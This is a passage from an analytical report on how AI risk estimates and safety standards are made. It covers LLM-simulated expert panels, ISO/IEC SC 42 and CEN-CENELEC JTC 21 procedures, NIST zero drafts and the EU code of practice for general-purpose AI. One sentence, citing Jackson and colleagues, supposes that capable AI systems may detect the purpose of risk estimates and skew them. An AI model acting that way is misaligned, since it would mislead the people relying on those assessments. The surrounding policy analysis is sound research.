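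Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea more widely in *Scalable Delphi*. (Fritz also worked on the ransomware study.) They ran panels of five simulated experts, with a language model as mediator to summarise the answers between rounds. Their main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task | Compared with | Result | Cost and time per language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, given other agents' scores | Published scores on three benchmarks | Correlation of 0.91 to 0.98; average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points | $29–119 and 3–34 minutes per benchmark |
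| Malware pilot | The two human groups | GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5 points on average, Opus 4.1 by 13 | $1.69 and 5 minutes (GPT-5.1) |
| Ransomware study | Nine human experts | Close on probabilities, sometimes far apart on quantities | $11–76 and 11 minutes |
| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | 14 human experts | About half the human median for 2050 under strong warming | $17–74 and 13–24 minutes |

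By comparison, a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

The benchmark predictions were good, since guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have given larger errors, of 12 to 20 points. Memory does not explain the result, because the language models did much worse when asked to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without seeing the other agents' results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels were using what they knew about the systems. The panels' stated ranges were less reliable, and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

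The results on the malware pilot are harder to interpret. The two human groups differed by 17 points on average, so GPT-5.1 could not match the first group without missing the second by at least 11. In earlier experiments, the SaferAI team had found that its own simulated experts resembled the more conservative humans. A language model seems able to reproduce either side of the dispute, depending on which model the organiser uses and how they prompt it, so its estimates do not help anyone decide which side is right.

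The choice of language model mattered most for quantities. These are the final medians in the ransomware study for the most capable AI system, with the two rows multiplied together at the bottom:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

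An organiser who switched from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would get an expected number of attacks about 19 times as high. Both panels gave the same kinds of reasons for a ceiling, such as law enforcement and the limits of the criminal market, so the organiser could not have used those reasons to decide which number to trust.

### Objections to simulated experts

The five simulated experts are one language model with five job descriptions, so their diversity may be mostly superficial. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models was still 4.4. In the malware pilot, five identical "superforecasters"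 also gave nearly the same average as the five specialists.

Using more language models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine language models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

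*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. The test involved classifying items rather than estimating risks, so the exact figure may not carry over. Human experts share errors too, as Dalkey's students did, but an organiser can at least recruit people with different jobs and different access to unpublished facts.

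Lorenz and Fritz accept much of this. They advise users to judge uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different language models, rather than by the final spread within one panel. That is sensible, but it means ignoring the narrow final range, even though that range looks most like a finding.

A more basic difficulty is that, unlike the benchmark questions, the real questions have no answers to check estimates against. Predicting an AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz reply that nobody can check human experts on such questions either, so the best available approach is to look for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. That is reasonable, but passing these tests rules out only some kinds of error, and the panels agreed least on the open-ended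 quantities that no benchmark covers.

One error in their study shows how easily such a panel can go wrong unnoticed. The worksheet for the ransom question said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the one expert that read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the controlled feedback showed it was an outlier.

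The $165,000 did not appear in the Opus 4.1 panel's written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the longer reasoning traces, after noticing that the estimates were below the baseline. After they reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. They see it as an advantage that they could find the fault and repeat the exercise in minutes, which would have taken weeks with a human panel. But the human experts had read the question correctly the first time. The same misreading lowers an estimate by 70%, which is also the largest gap that the SaferAI team reported between its simulated and human experts on quantities, so that gap may have had the same cause.

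Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add two concerns. The first is that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is circular, and more capable systems may detect what the estimates are for and skew them. The second is that policymakers may distrust a simulated panel even if it is accurate, because human experts have a standing that software lacks. A committee can call a human expert to a hearing and ask about conflicts of interest. Responsibility for a simulated panel falls on whoever chose the language model and wrote the prompts, so a standard that relied on such a panel should name that person and disclose the model and prompts.

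Jackson and colleagues favour combining language models with human experts, because few people know both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity. For now, the safest use of language models is probably to rehearse with a simulated panel before consulting people. The rehearsal can expose ambiguous questions and show which of fifty numbers affect the total enough to justify using a human expert's time.

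### What a preset structure leaves out

The main benefit of a preset structure is that it shows exactly where experts disagree. Two experts whose estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, which tells them what evidence to look for. An organiser can also see which step stops most attacks, and so where a safeguard would do the most good.

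Splitting a risk model into finer steps does not always improve it. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network draws on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, including methods nobody has listed. Splitting that step into specific methods makes each part easier to estimate but leaves out the unlisted ones. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also warned that a very detailed model built on little data gives a false sense of accuracy. The parts of a detailed model are also rarely independent. Ten numbers form 45 pairs that might be related, and most current risk models treat them all as unrelated. In the ransomware model, for example, a higher chance of success does not attract more attackers, though in reality it probably would.

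The largest omission is whatever the team did not think of. Because the team favoured attacks with a history, the method is weakest on new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars on its own initiative. Risk modellers normally allow for this with a "leak" term, the chance that harm occurs by a route outside the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple, but an organiser could ask the experts to estimate it. The mechanics overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree, which suggests that the experts' estimates would be too low, though still better than zero.

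Until then, a standard can use such a model only to show that a system's risk is too high. If the estimates are sound and the risk from the modelled attacks alone exceeds the limit, the total risk does too. If it falls below the limit, the developer has learned little about whether the system is safe, because the missing attacks could push the total over the limit. Rare but enormous losses make this worse, because the experts' ranges describe the average yearly damage and not how bad a single year could get.

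Jackson and colleagues warn that a risk model's structure is hard to change once a team has chosen it. With a human panel, adding a step can mean asking every expert for another set of estimates. They suggest that the field maintain several risk models with different structures and compare the results. If the models give different totals for the damage but rank the same safeguard first, a committee can still act on the ranking. Simulated panels could make this affordable, because an organiser can try a dozen structures at $11 to $76 a run and then consult human experts only on those that change the answer.

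## Standing committees of nominated experts

In formal standards committees, national bodies vote on a project's scope before drafting starts, and nominated experts then argue over the text, sometimes for years. These experts have much more control over the wording than a Delphi panel has, but they can do little about a badly chosen scope. In a quantitative risk model, by contrast, one team usually chooses the structure and the experts fill in the numbers.

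Two committees do most of the formal work on AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes international standards under the joint committee of ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act.

### From proposal to publication

A project in SC 42 starts with a form that gives its title, its scope and the reasons for it. The sponsor, often a national body, can attach a first draft, which is one use for NIST's zero drafts. The participating national bodies vote on the proposal, and at least five of them must also promise to supply experts.

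Those experts join a working group in a personal capacity. For example, an engineer who works for a bank and is nominated by the Danish body officially speaks for neither Denmark nor the bank. The experts write the standard, but only the national bodies vote on the finished text, usually after consulting a "mirror committee" at home that follows the same subject.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | What participants can still change |
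|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A sponsor submits a title and scope | National bodies, by vote | Whether the project exists and what it covers |
| Working draft | Nominated experts write the text | The working group, by consensus | Almost anything within the scope |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | The committee's leadership, which judges whether there is consensus | Any clause, if the committee accepts the comment |
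| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment for about three months | National bodies, by vote | Individual clauses |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no | National bodies, by vote | Nothing |
| Publication | The central office issues the standard | The central office | Editing errors |

ISO and IEC can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

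JTC 21 follows a similar path. National bodies from 34 countries vote, and the votes of larger countries count for more. All of them must adopt a European standard once it is published and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Some projects go through both committees in parallel, such as one led by SC 42 on how AI systems should log events. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a three-month ballot on the logging draft would open in November 2025. It invited JTC 21's experts to work on the ballot with their national bodies.

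National bodies submit comments on a standard form, with one row per comment. They enter their name, the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), their objection and proposed new wording, and the committee records its decision in the last column. For example, if a draft on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) calls for "enough" testers, a national body could object that this is vague and propose "at least five testers who did not build the system". The committee can accept, change or reject the proposal, but it must record an answer, which is more careful treatment than comments get in most Delphi studies.

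The form is useful to people who want to improve a clause, but much less useful to those who think the whole approach is wrong, because they have no replacement wording to offer. Some participants in the survey on thresholds had the same difficulty when they doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool.

If the committee's leadership cannot resolve sustained opposition, the project can still go ahead. A national body can then vote against the draft or appeal, first to the joint committee above SC 42 and then to the management boards of ISO and IEC. An individual expert cannot appeal. If the eight people who would have to operate an unpopular safeguard came from eight countries and were outnumbered in each, no national body would be likely to take up their objection.

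Voting by country can also hide how experts are divided. Suppose four national bodies each consult five experts and vote with the majority. In three countries the experts favour the draft by three to two, and in the fourth all five oppose it. The draft gets three of the four votes and passes under the ISO/IEC rule, although 11 of the 20 experts are against it. National committees usually look for consensus instead of taking a majority vote, so the distortion is probably smaller in practice, but the published result would not show how large it was.

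### How firmly the scope is fixed

Members can change a project's scope after the proposal stage, but only with approval. In 2025 JTC 21 approved new scopes for both parts of its "trustworthiness framework", one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. A participant who thinks a project covers the wrong thing can therefore seek a change, although this takes longer than raising the issue in an open workshop.

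Committees usually need a new project or an amendment to cover a new subject. At a panel in February 2026, Kshitij Bathla of the Bureau of Indian Standards said SC 42 had first defined AI, then generative AI, and was now discussing agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026). In November 2025, ETUC had listed the amendments that would add agentic AI to SC 42's basic terminology as a "new project to come".

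At the same panel, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued that standards for processes can last while specific evaluations need regular updates. That seems right, so a committee could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and leave the choice of test to a separate document that can be revised in weeks. That document would contain many of the most important decisions, so the people writing it would need a fair procedure too.

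### The standards for the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act.

The Commission therefore set much of the agenda before the experts met to draft. The committees missed their first deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committees also missed.

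In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed their requirements were, and how they fitted together.

JTC 21 also could not simply adopt SC 42's work. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission ruled it out for the Act's rules on quality management because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's. ISO and IEC define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the chance that a product loses money, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Experts can do years of good work and still produce a text that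 a regulator can't use if the two start from different definitions.

The technical board of CEN and CENELEC took three measures in autumn 2025, which ETUC describes:

- It stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through their public enquiry.
- It allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.
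- It asked for small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments".

Some of the experts in the working groups objected. JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take their concerns into account.

National bodies vote at the enquiry on a draft that the committee may then change in response to comments. If it makes technical changes and skips the final vote, companies will follow a text that no national body has voted on, which is good reason for concern. Small drafting groups are also a concern, because the experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers can spare them, and other experts would see the text only when it was nearly finished. A small group need not be worse at judging, since Delphi experiments found no clear difference in accuracy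 among panels of 3 to 11 people.

The measures had produced little by late 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline, and the rest were still in development. The new drafting groups were not responsible for that standard, because its working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the board began the meeting that created the drafting groups. The enquiry and remaining steps still took another year.

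This weakens the argument that a fixed agenda helps a process finish on time. The Commission fixed the subjects and the date, but the committees still spent years on the text. An open agenda might have taken longer, but there is no comparable case to check against.

In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment postponing the law's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It gave the missing standards as one of the reasons. A company that would rather meet the rules later now has less reason to hurry its experts, although nothing suggests that anyone stalled on purpose. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, which should limit the benefit of stalling, but in February 2026 it was not planning to.

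The requested standards also leave out most of the catastrophic risks that the expert surveys covered. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code of practice instead.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on members' employers, but pointed to a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

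That figure doesn't settle the dispute. In its reply, the Commission gave no response rate and no separate count for each group, and an "independent" may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. This is why the complaint included a request that consultants declare their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because one person with a full-time standards job can write more of a draft than ten who attend when they can.

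To make representation more balanced, the EU recognises and funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. All four follow JTC 21. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The consumer group has experts in every working group, while the environmental group mostly monitors the work. None of the four can vote on a standard, because only national bodies vote.

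Taking part internationally is even harder, because membership takes time and travel. ETUC's newsletter exists to help more kinds of people take part, but none of its contributors could attend SC 42's plenary meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they reported on it from the documents. This is only one meeting, but it suggests that attending is hard even for people working to widen participation.

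Industry's supporters have a reasonable case. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. More companies are now interested. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said at the February panel that the company had not invested heavily in standards before, but that standards were now an "utmost priority" because regulation refers to ones that do not exist yet. Industry expertise is most useful for deciding whether a test is practical. But it gives a company no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, and a standards committee often settles both questions in the same clause.

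Outsiders can't easily find out which experts made these decisions. JTC 21's online platform requires a login and shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. Under a code of conduct, participants should not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. A good Delphi study tells the public who was on the panel but hides from the panelists who gave which answer, which reduces social pressure. JTC 21's experts meet face to face, so keeping their identities from the public does not protect a junior expert from a powerful colleague.

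The Commission's account of its role has changed. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the complainant that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they write it. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with a 2016 court ruling that required detailed monitoring of the work. In February 2026, the Commission replied that it did have a central role before, during and after the drafting, but could not interfere in technical content.

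It also argued that the public's right to see harmonised standards, which the EU's top court upheld in 2024, begins only when the Official Journal cites them and does not cover drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the court had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

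CEN and CENELEC could answer much of the criticism without publishing names. They could report how many experts in each working group work for each type of employer or client, how many comments came from each type, and how many of those the committee accepted. The comment forms already record each decision, so the main extra work would be collecting the affiliations.

### Expert bodies that do not hold ballots

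The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to chair it. The government's notice about how the report is made, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

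Governments nominate the panel's members, much as national bodies nominate experts to SC 42, but the panel only advises the chair. Under the published principles and procedures, the process should be open, draw on a range of expertise and evaluate the evidence. Under the same rules, the writers should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and the report may include dissenting views.

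This is closer to elicitation than a standards ballot is, because readers can see the disagreement. It would be closer still if the procedures required the report to include dissent instead of just allowing it. The report can leave questions open because nobody has to comply with it. A standard has to tell developers what to do, so the committee writing it has to choose an answer. The committee could still use the report to find out which clauses depend on disputed evidence.

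The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, works on a narrower subject. Its members come from nine countries and the EU. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul alongside companies and civil society groups. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what the document covers:

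- how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose benchmarks to match
- how to make results comparable
- how to draw out a model's full ability
- how to run the tests and keep records

The institutes wrote the document for outside organisations that test AI systems. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST.

Individual members also took on questions that the network had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short. Dividing questions among members is an easy way to share control of an agenda, and work can proceed before everyone agrees on one text. But somebody then has to reconcile the answers. For example, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible while withholding details that could help attackers, and evaluators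 will need to agree on which details to withhold.

The network took about two years to produce its first document, while the first AI Act standard took more than three. But the network had an easier task, because its guidance has no legal effect and did not have to pass a vote of 34 national bodies. The two kinds of work can still inform each other. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore government official, said at the February panel that she hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year. The UK institute also set out a plan for technical best practice in October 2026. If evaluators try a method before it reaches SC 42, the committee can base its discussion on results instead of predictions.

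### A standards body run by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body without government oversight, The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They based the plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

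The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money for skilled staff and large-scale testing would "likely mostly come from industry". Such a body could probably work faster than volunteers who meet a few times a year, but it would depend on the companies whose models it judges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and asked who would write the rules.

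Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled the membership rules for their planned AI safety body, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the original report. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first evaluations, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The body would itself write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating. In SC 42, national bodies vote on a project's scope before drafting starts, whereas here three companies could end up choosing the scope, and therefore which of their competitors have to be tested.

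## Drafting in public rounds: the US zero drafts and the EU code of practice

NIST and the European Commission have both tried a more open process than three companies choosing a scope among themselves. A small group writes and publishes a draft, takes comments from a wide range of people and publishes a new version. NIST has used this process for its zero drafts since 2025, and the Commission used it for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both texts changed in line with some of the comments, but it is hard to tell which comments led to the changes because neither organiser published a reply to each one.

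### How a zero draft reaches a standards body

NIST started the zero drafts as a pilot in March 2025, after hearing two complaints about AI standards again and again: they take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. NIST considers the two especially hard to fix together, presumably because every new group of participants brings views that somebody has to reconcile. Its solution is to consult widely before the formal process begins, so that a standards committee starts from a detailed text. The pilot has five steps:

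1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to put first, how to scope them and what to include.
2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects.
3. After taking comments on the outline, it publishes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST offered four topics and took up two: documenting AI datasets and models, and testing AI systems. It set aside a map of terms for the parts of an AI system, and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of AI-generated content. NIST says it chose the topics based on comments and then adjusted their scopes to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, but its project page doesn't show how many people asked for each topic.

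People could give NIST their views by email or at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists a standards coordination working group and NIST's AI consortium as sources of input. NIST accepts comments on the process and suggestions for topics outside its list. Participants therefore have more say over the agenda than a Delphi panel usually has, although NIST still chooses the topics.

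Early commenters can challenge a draft's framing. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), NIST asked reviewers what was wrong with the general direction and which sections were missing. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, replied that evaluating AI involves more than the activities in the title, and listed others such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact.

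Part of this dispute is about what "evaluation" means. NIST's outline defines it broadly, as finding out how far something meets a set of criteria, and treats testing as one method among many. Benchmarking fits that definition easily, but exploratory testing fits less well because people often explore a system when they don't yet know which criteria matter. This is common with new AI models, so the objection deserves an answer in the next version.

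NIST took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025, but at the end of July 2026 its project page still had only an outline. The planned standard will leave out specific test methods because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise them, so a committee won't be able to use it to decide which test should delay a model's release.

### What changed between outline and draft

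The documentation topic has progressed further. It covers the record that a developer publishes about a dataset or model, with sections such as intended use, training and test results. Outsiders often have little other evidence of whether a developer looked for a particular danger.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) outlined the plan. According to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation on it ran for five weeks, from 12 September to 17 October 2025. NIST ranked its questions by importance so that reviewers with little time could answer the most important ones first, and other organisers could do the same. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) then turned the outline into a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. NIST released it on 30 July 2026 and set a deadline of 16 September, nearly seven weeks later.

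Several groups published their comments on the outline, so anyone can compare their requests with what NIST did. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for separate levels of detail for the public, business customers and regulators (*Business Software Alliance Comments*, 2025). Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted less prescriptive language and fewer technical details. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil society group, wanted NIST to cover whole AI systems and say more about governance, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

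| Request | Who asked | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use less prescriptive language | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Developers should fill in every field | 2 of 15 fields required, 3 recommended, 10 optional |
| Leave out training settings | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Developers should describe them | Developers may describe them |
| Separate levels for different audiences | BSA | One public template for datasets and one for models | The same two, plus optional "profiles" |
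| Cover whole AI systems | CDT | Out of scope, a "natural future extension" | Out of scope, "left to future work" |
| Treat governance more fully | CDT | A field for models only | A field for models and one for datasets, both recommended |

The second row is the easiest to trace. The outline advised developers to describe how they trained a model, including its "hyperparameter configurations", the settings that developers choose before training begins, such as how large a step the model takes with each correction. Richards asked NIST to omit these settings, calling them sensitive. Amironesei and Dunietz kept them but changed "should" to "may". Under the ISO and IEC conventions that both texts follow, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" only a permission. Neither version would have required companies to publish their settings, so the Chamber's request removed only a recommendation.

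The same change to most of the other fields matters more. The only required field in each template is the one that identifies the dataset or model, so a developer could conform to the main model template with a document that only names the model. The field for evaluation results, which may include an analysis of risks, is optional. The draft also has an annex, called the default profile, with more detailed fields and more requirements, but a company can modify this profile or use another one.

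NIST did make some things stricter. A developer that publishes information belonging in one of the fields has to put it there, so readers can at least compare the developers that choose to disclose. NIST also narrowed one excuse for leaving things out, though neither industry letter asked for this. The outline advised developers to omit "legally compromising" information, and the draft changed this to "legally impermissible". A company might have used the older wording to withhold a fact that could lose it a lawsuit, but the newer wording applies only if the law forbids publication.

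Profiles are the most interesting addition because they let participants decide some of what the template includes. Anyone can write a profile that adds fields for a particular industry, region or level of risk. A profile can also make optional fields compulsory, but not the reverse. A group of hospitals could use one to require evaluation results from every developer that wants to sell to them. Another could match the template to EU rules, which might meet BSA's request that the standard fit with existing ones.

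CDT had less success with its main point, that the draft should cover whole systems and not only models. A chatbot usually combines a model with other software, such as a filter that blocks answers about weapons. The draft covers only the model, so its templates have no place for the filter, even where the filter is the main safeguard. NIST had reported "substantial interest" in documenting whole systems but narrowed the scope anyway. In its comments, CDT pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. In the July draft, NIST still justifies the exclusion by a "dearth of literature" and doesn't explain why those frameworks fall short. It also gives a new reason, that it found no principled way to include some components and leave out others, and asks reviewers for suggestions.

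### Why a comparison of versions cannot replace an answer

The table does not establish that industry pressure produced the softer language. Industry may have got most of what it wanted, and the draft's foreword singles it out among those who told NIST that a standard would save them time. But NIST had asked every reviewer which fields should be compulsory, and other reviewers may have favoured the same changes. NIST may also have decided on its own that a flexible template was more likely to pass a vote in an international committee.

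The two industry letters also contradict each other. Richards praised the outline for its suitable exceptions for security, privacy and proprietary information, while BSA complained that it would necessarily force companies to reveal trade secrets. BSA's reading seems overstated, since companies could fill in "any subset" of the suggested details and were told to omit proprietary information. An organiser who counted both letters as requests for more protection of secrets would miss that Richards thought the outline already provided it.

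Only NIST knows how it weighed these comments, and it has not published a list of them with its replies. It makes submissions part of the public record and may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document. NIST explains a few choices in the July draft's notes to reviewers, such as the one on whole systems, and mentions that people had asked for concrete examples. CDT cannot tell from these notes whether anyone at NIST looked at the frameworks it recommended.

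In their own draft, Amironesei and Dunietz give a reason to answer public comments. They advise developers who ask the public about their documentation to explain what input they received, whether they acted on it and why, because this can increase trust and accountability. The outline did not include this advice. They add, reasonably, that developers should weigh the benefit against the work involved. NIST may have done this for its own comments, and if so, it could tell the public.

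NIST will submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, SC 42 will have to record a decision on every comment from a national body. This makes the gap matter more, because people who comment while the text is easiest to change get no recorded answer, while national bodies that comment later do. SC 42 can also undo any change an early commenter achieved. In the outline, NIST expected no more influence over the result than a typical contributor, while in the draft it expects to "contribute heavily" but to be one voice among many.

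Nobody knows yet whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months to get from its announcement to the first full draft, and by then neither topic had reached a standards body. The pilot will have succeeded if SC 42 agrees on the text much faster than it would have agreed on a rough proposal, but the zero draft will mainly have added a stage to the process if the national bodies reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled.

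NIST gave reviewers 90 days, until 22 February 2027, to comment on SP 2400-801, its draft guideline on measuring uplift. It gave only 39 days for another draft it released in November, a set of terms for attacks on AI systems, according to its bulletin *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026). No international committee will vote on the uplift guideline or answer the comments that NIST leaves unanswered, so a published reply to commenters is more valuable here than for a zero draft, and NIST still has time to plan one.

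### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose AI by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office first ran a public consultation, which drew about 430 responses, and then divided the work among four groups:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models
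- technical measures to reduce those risks
- risk management and governance inside companies

The EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical measures. About 1,000 people took part, from AI developers, universities, civil society groups, publishers and elsewhere. They first met online on 30 September 2024, and the chairs published a draft six weeks later.

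| Version | Published | Comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | None |

Two weeks is little time for an organisation that has to consult its members before taking a position. NIST allowed five weeks for an outline that it didn't expect to finish for a year. The chairs had less freedom because the Act set their deadline, and they still missed it by almost ten weeks. However, they finished a little over nine months after the first meeting, while the first standard for the AI Act took more than three years. Much of the difference is probably because the chairs could settle a dispute by choosing a wording, whereas a standards committee has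 to seek consensus.

Participants could also ask in advance to speak at the online working group meetings held after a draft came out. The chairs picked only a few speakers, from different kinds of organisation. Some cap was unavoidable, because a meeting would have lasted almost 17 hours if each of 1,000 people had spoken for one minute.

Everyone else could type questions into Slido, an online tool that lets an audience vote for the questions it wants answered. Voting quickly shows what many people want to know, but it works badly for information that only one person has. A biologist who spots an error in a clause about pathogens may get few votes from an audience of lawyers and software engineers, a problem also seen in the hidden-profile experiments. Written comments didn't depend on votes, so the specialist's best chance was to write to the chairs within the two or three weeks allowed.

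### One provision through three drafts

The chairs' list of systemic risks shows what comments could and could not change. The list matters to developers because a company that signs the code has to assess every risk on it for each of its most capable models.

The first draft listed six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft narrowed discrimination to illegal discrimination. In the third draft, the chairs cut the compulsory list to four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could consider, which also included other threats to fundamental rights.

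AI companies had argued for a shorter list closer to the wording of the Act, and the Act gave the chairs a good reason to agree. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination probably doesn't meet this definition, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a new one can. Supporters of the longer list could reply that a powerful model used by thousands of employers can spread the same bias much further.

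Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that the Act names fundamental rights among the things systemic risks can harm, and that a voluntary list would let companies ignore them. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest.

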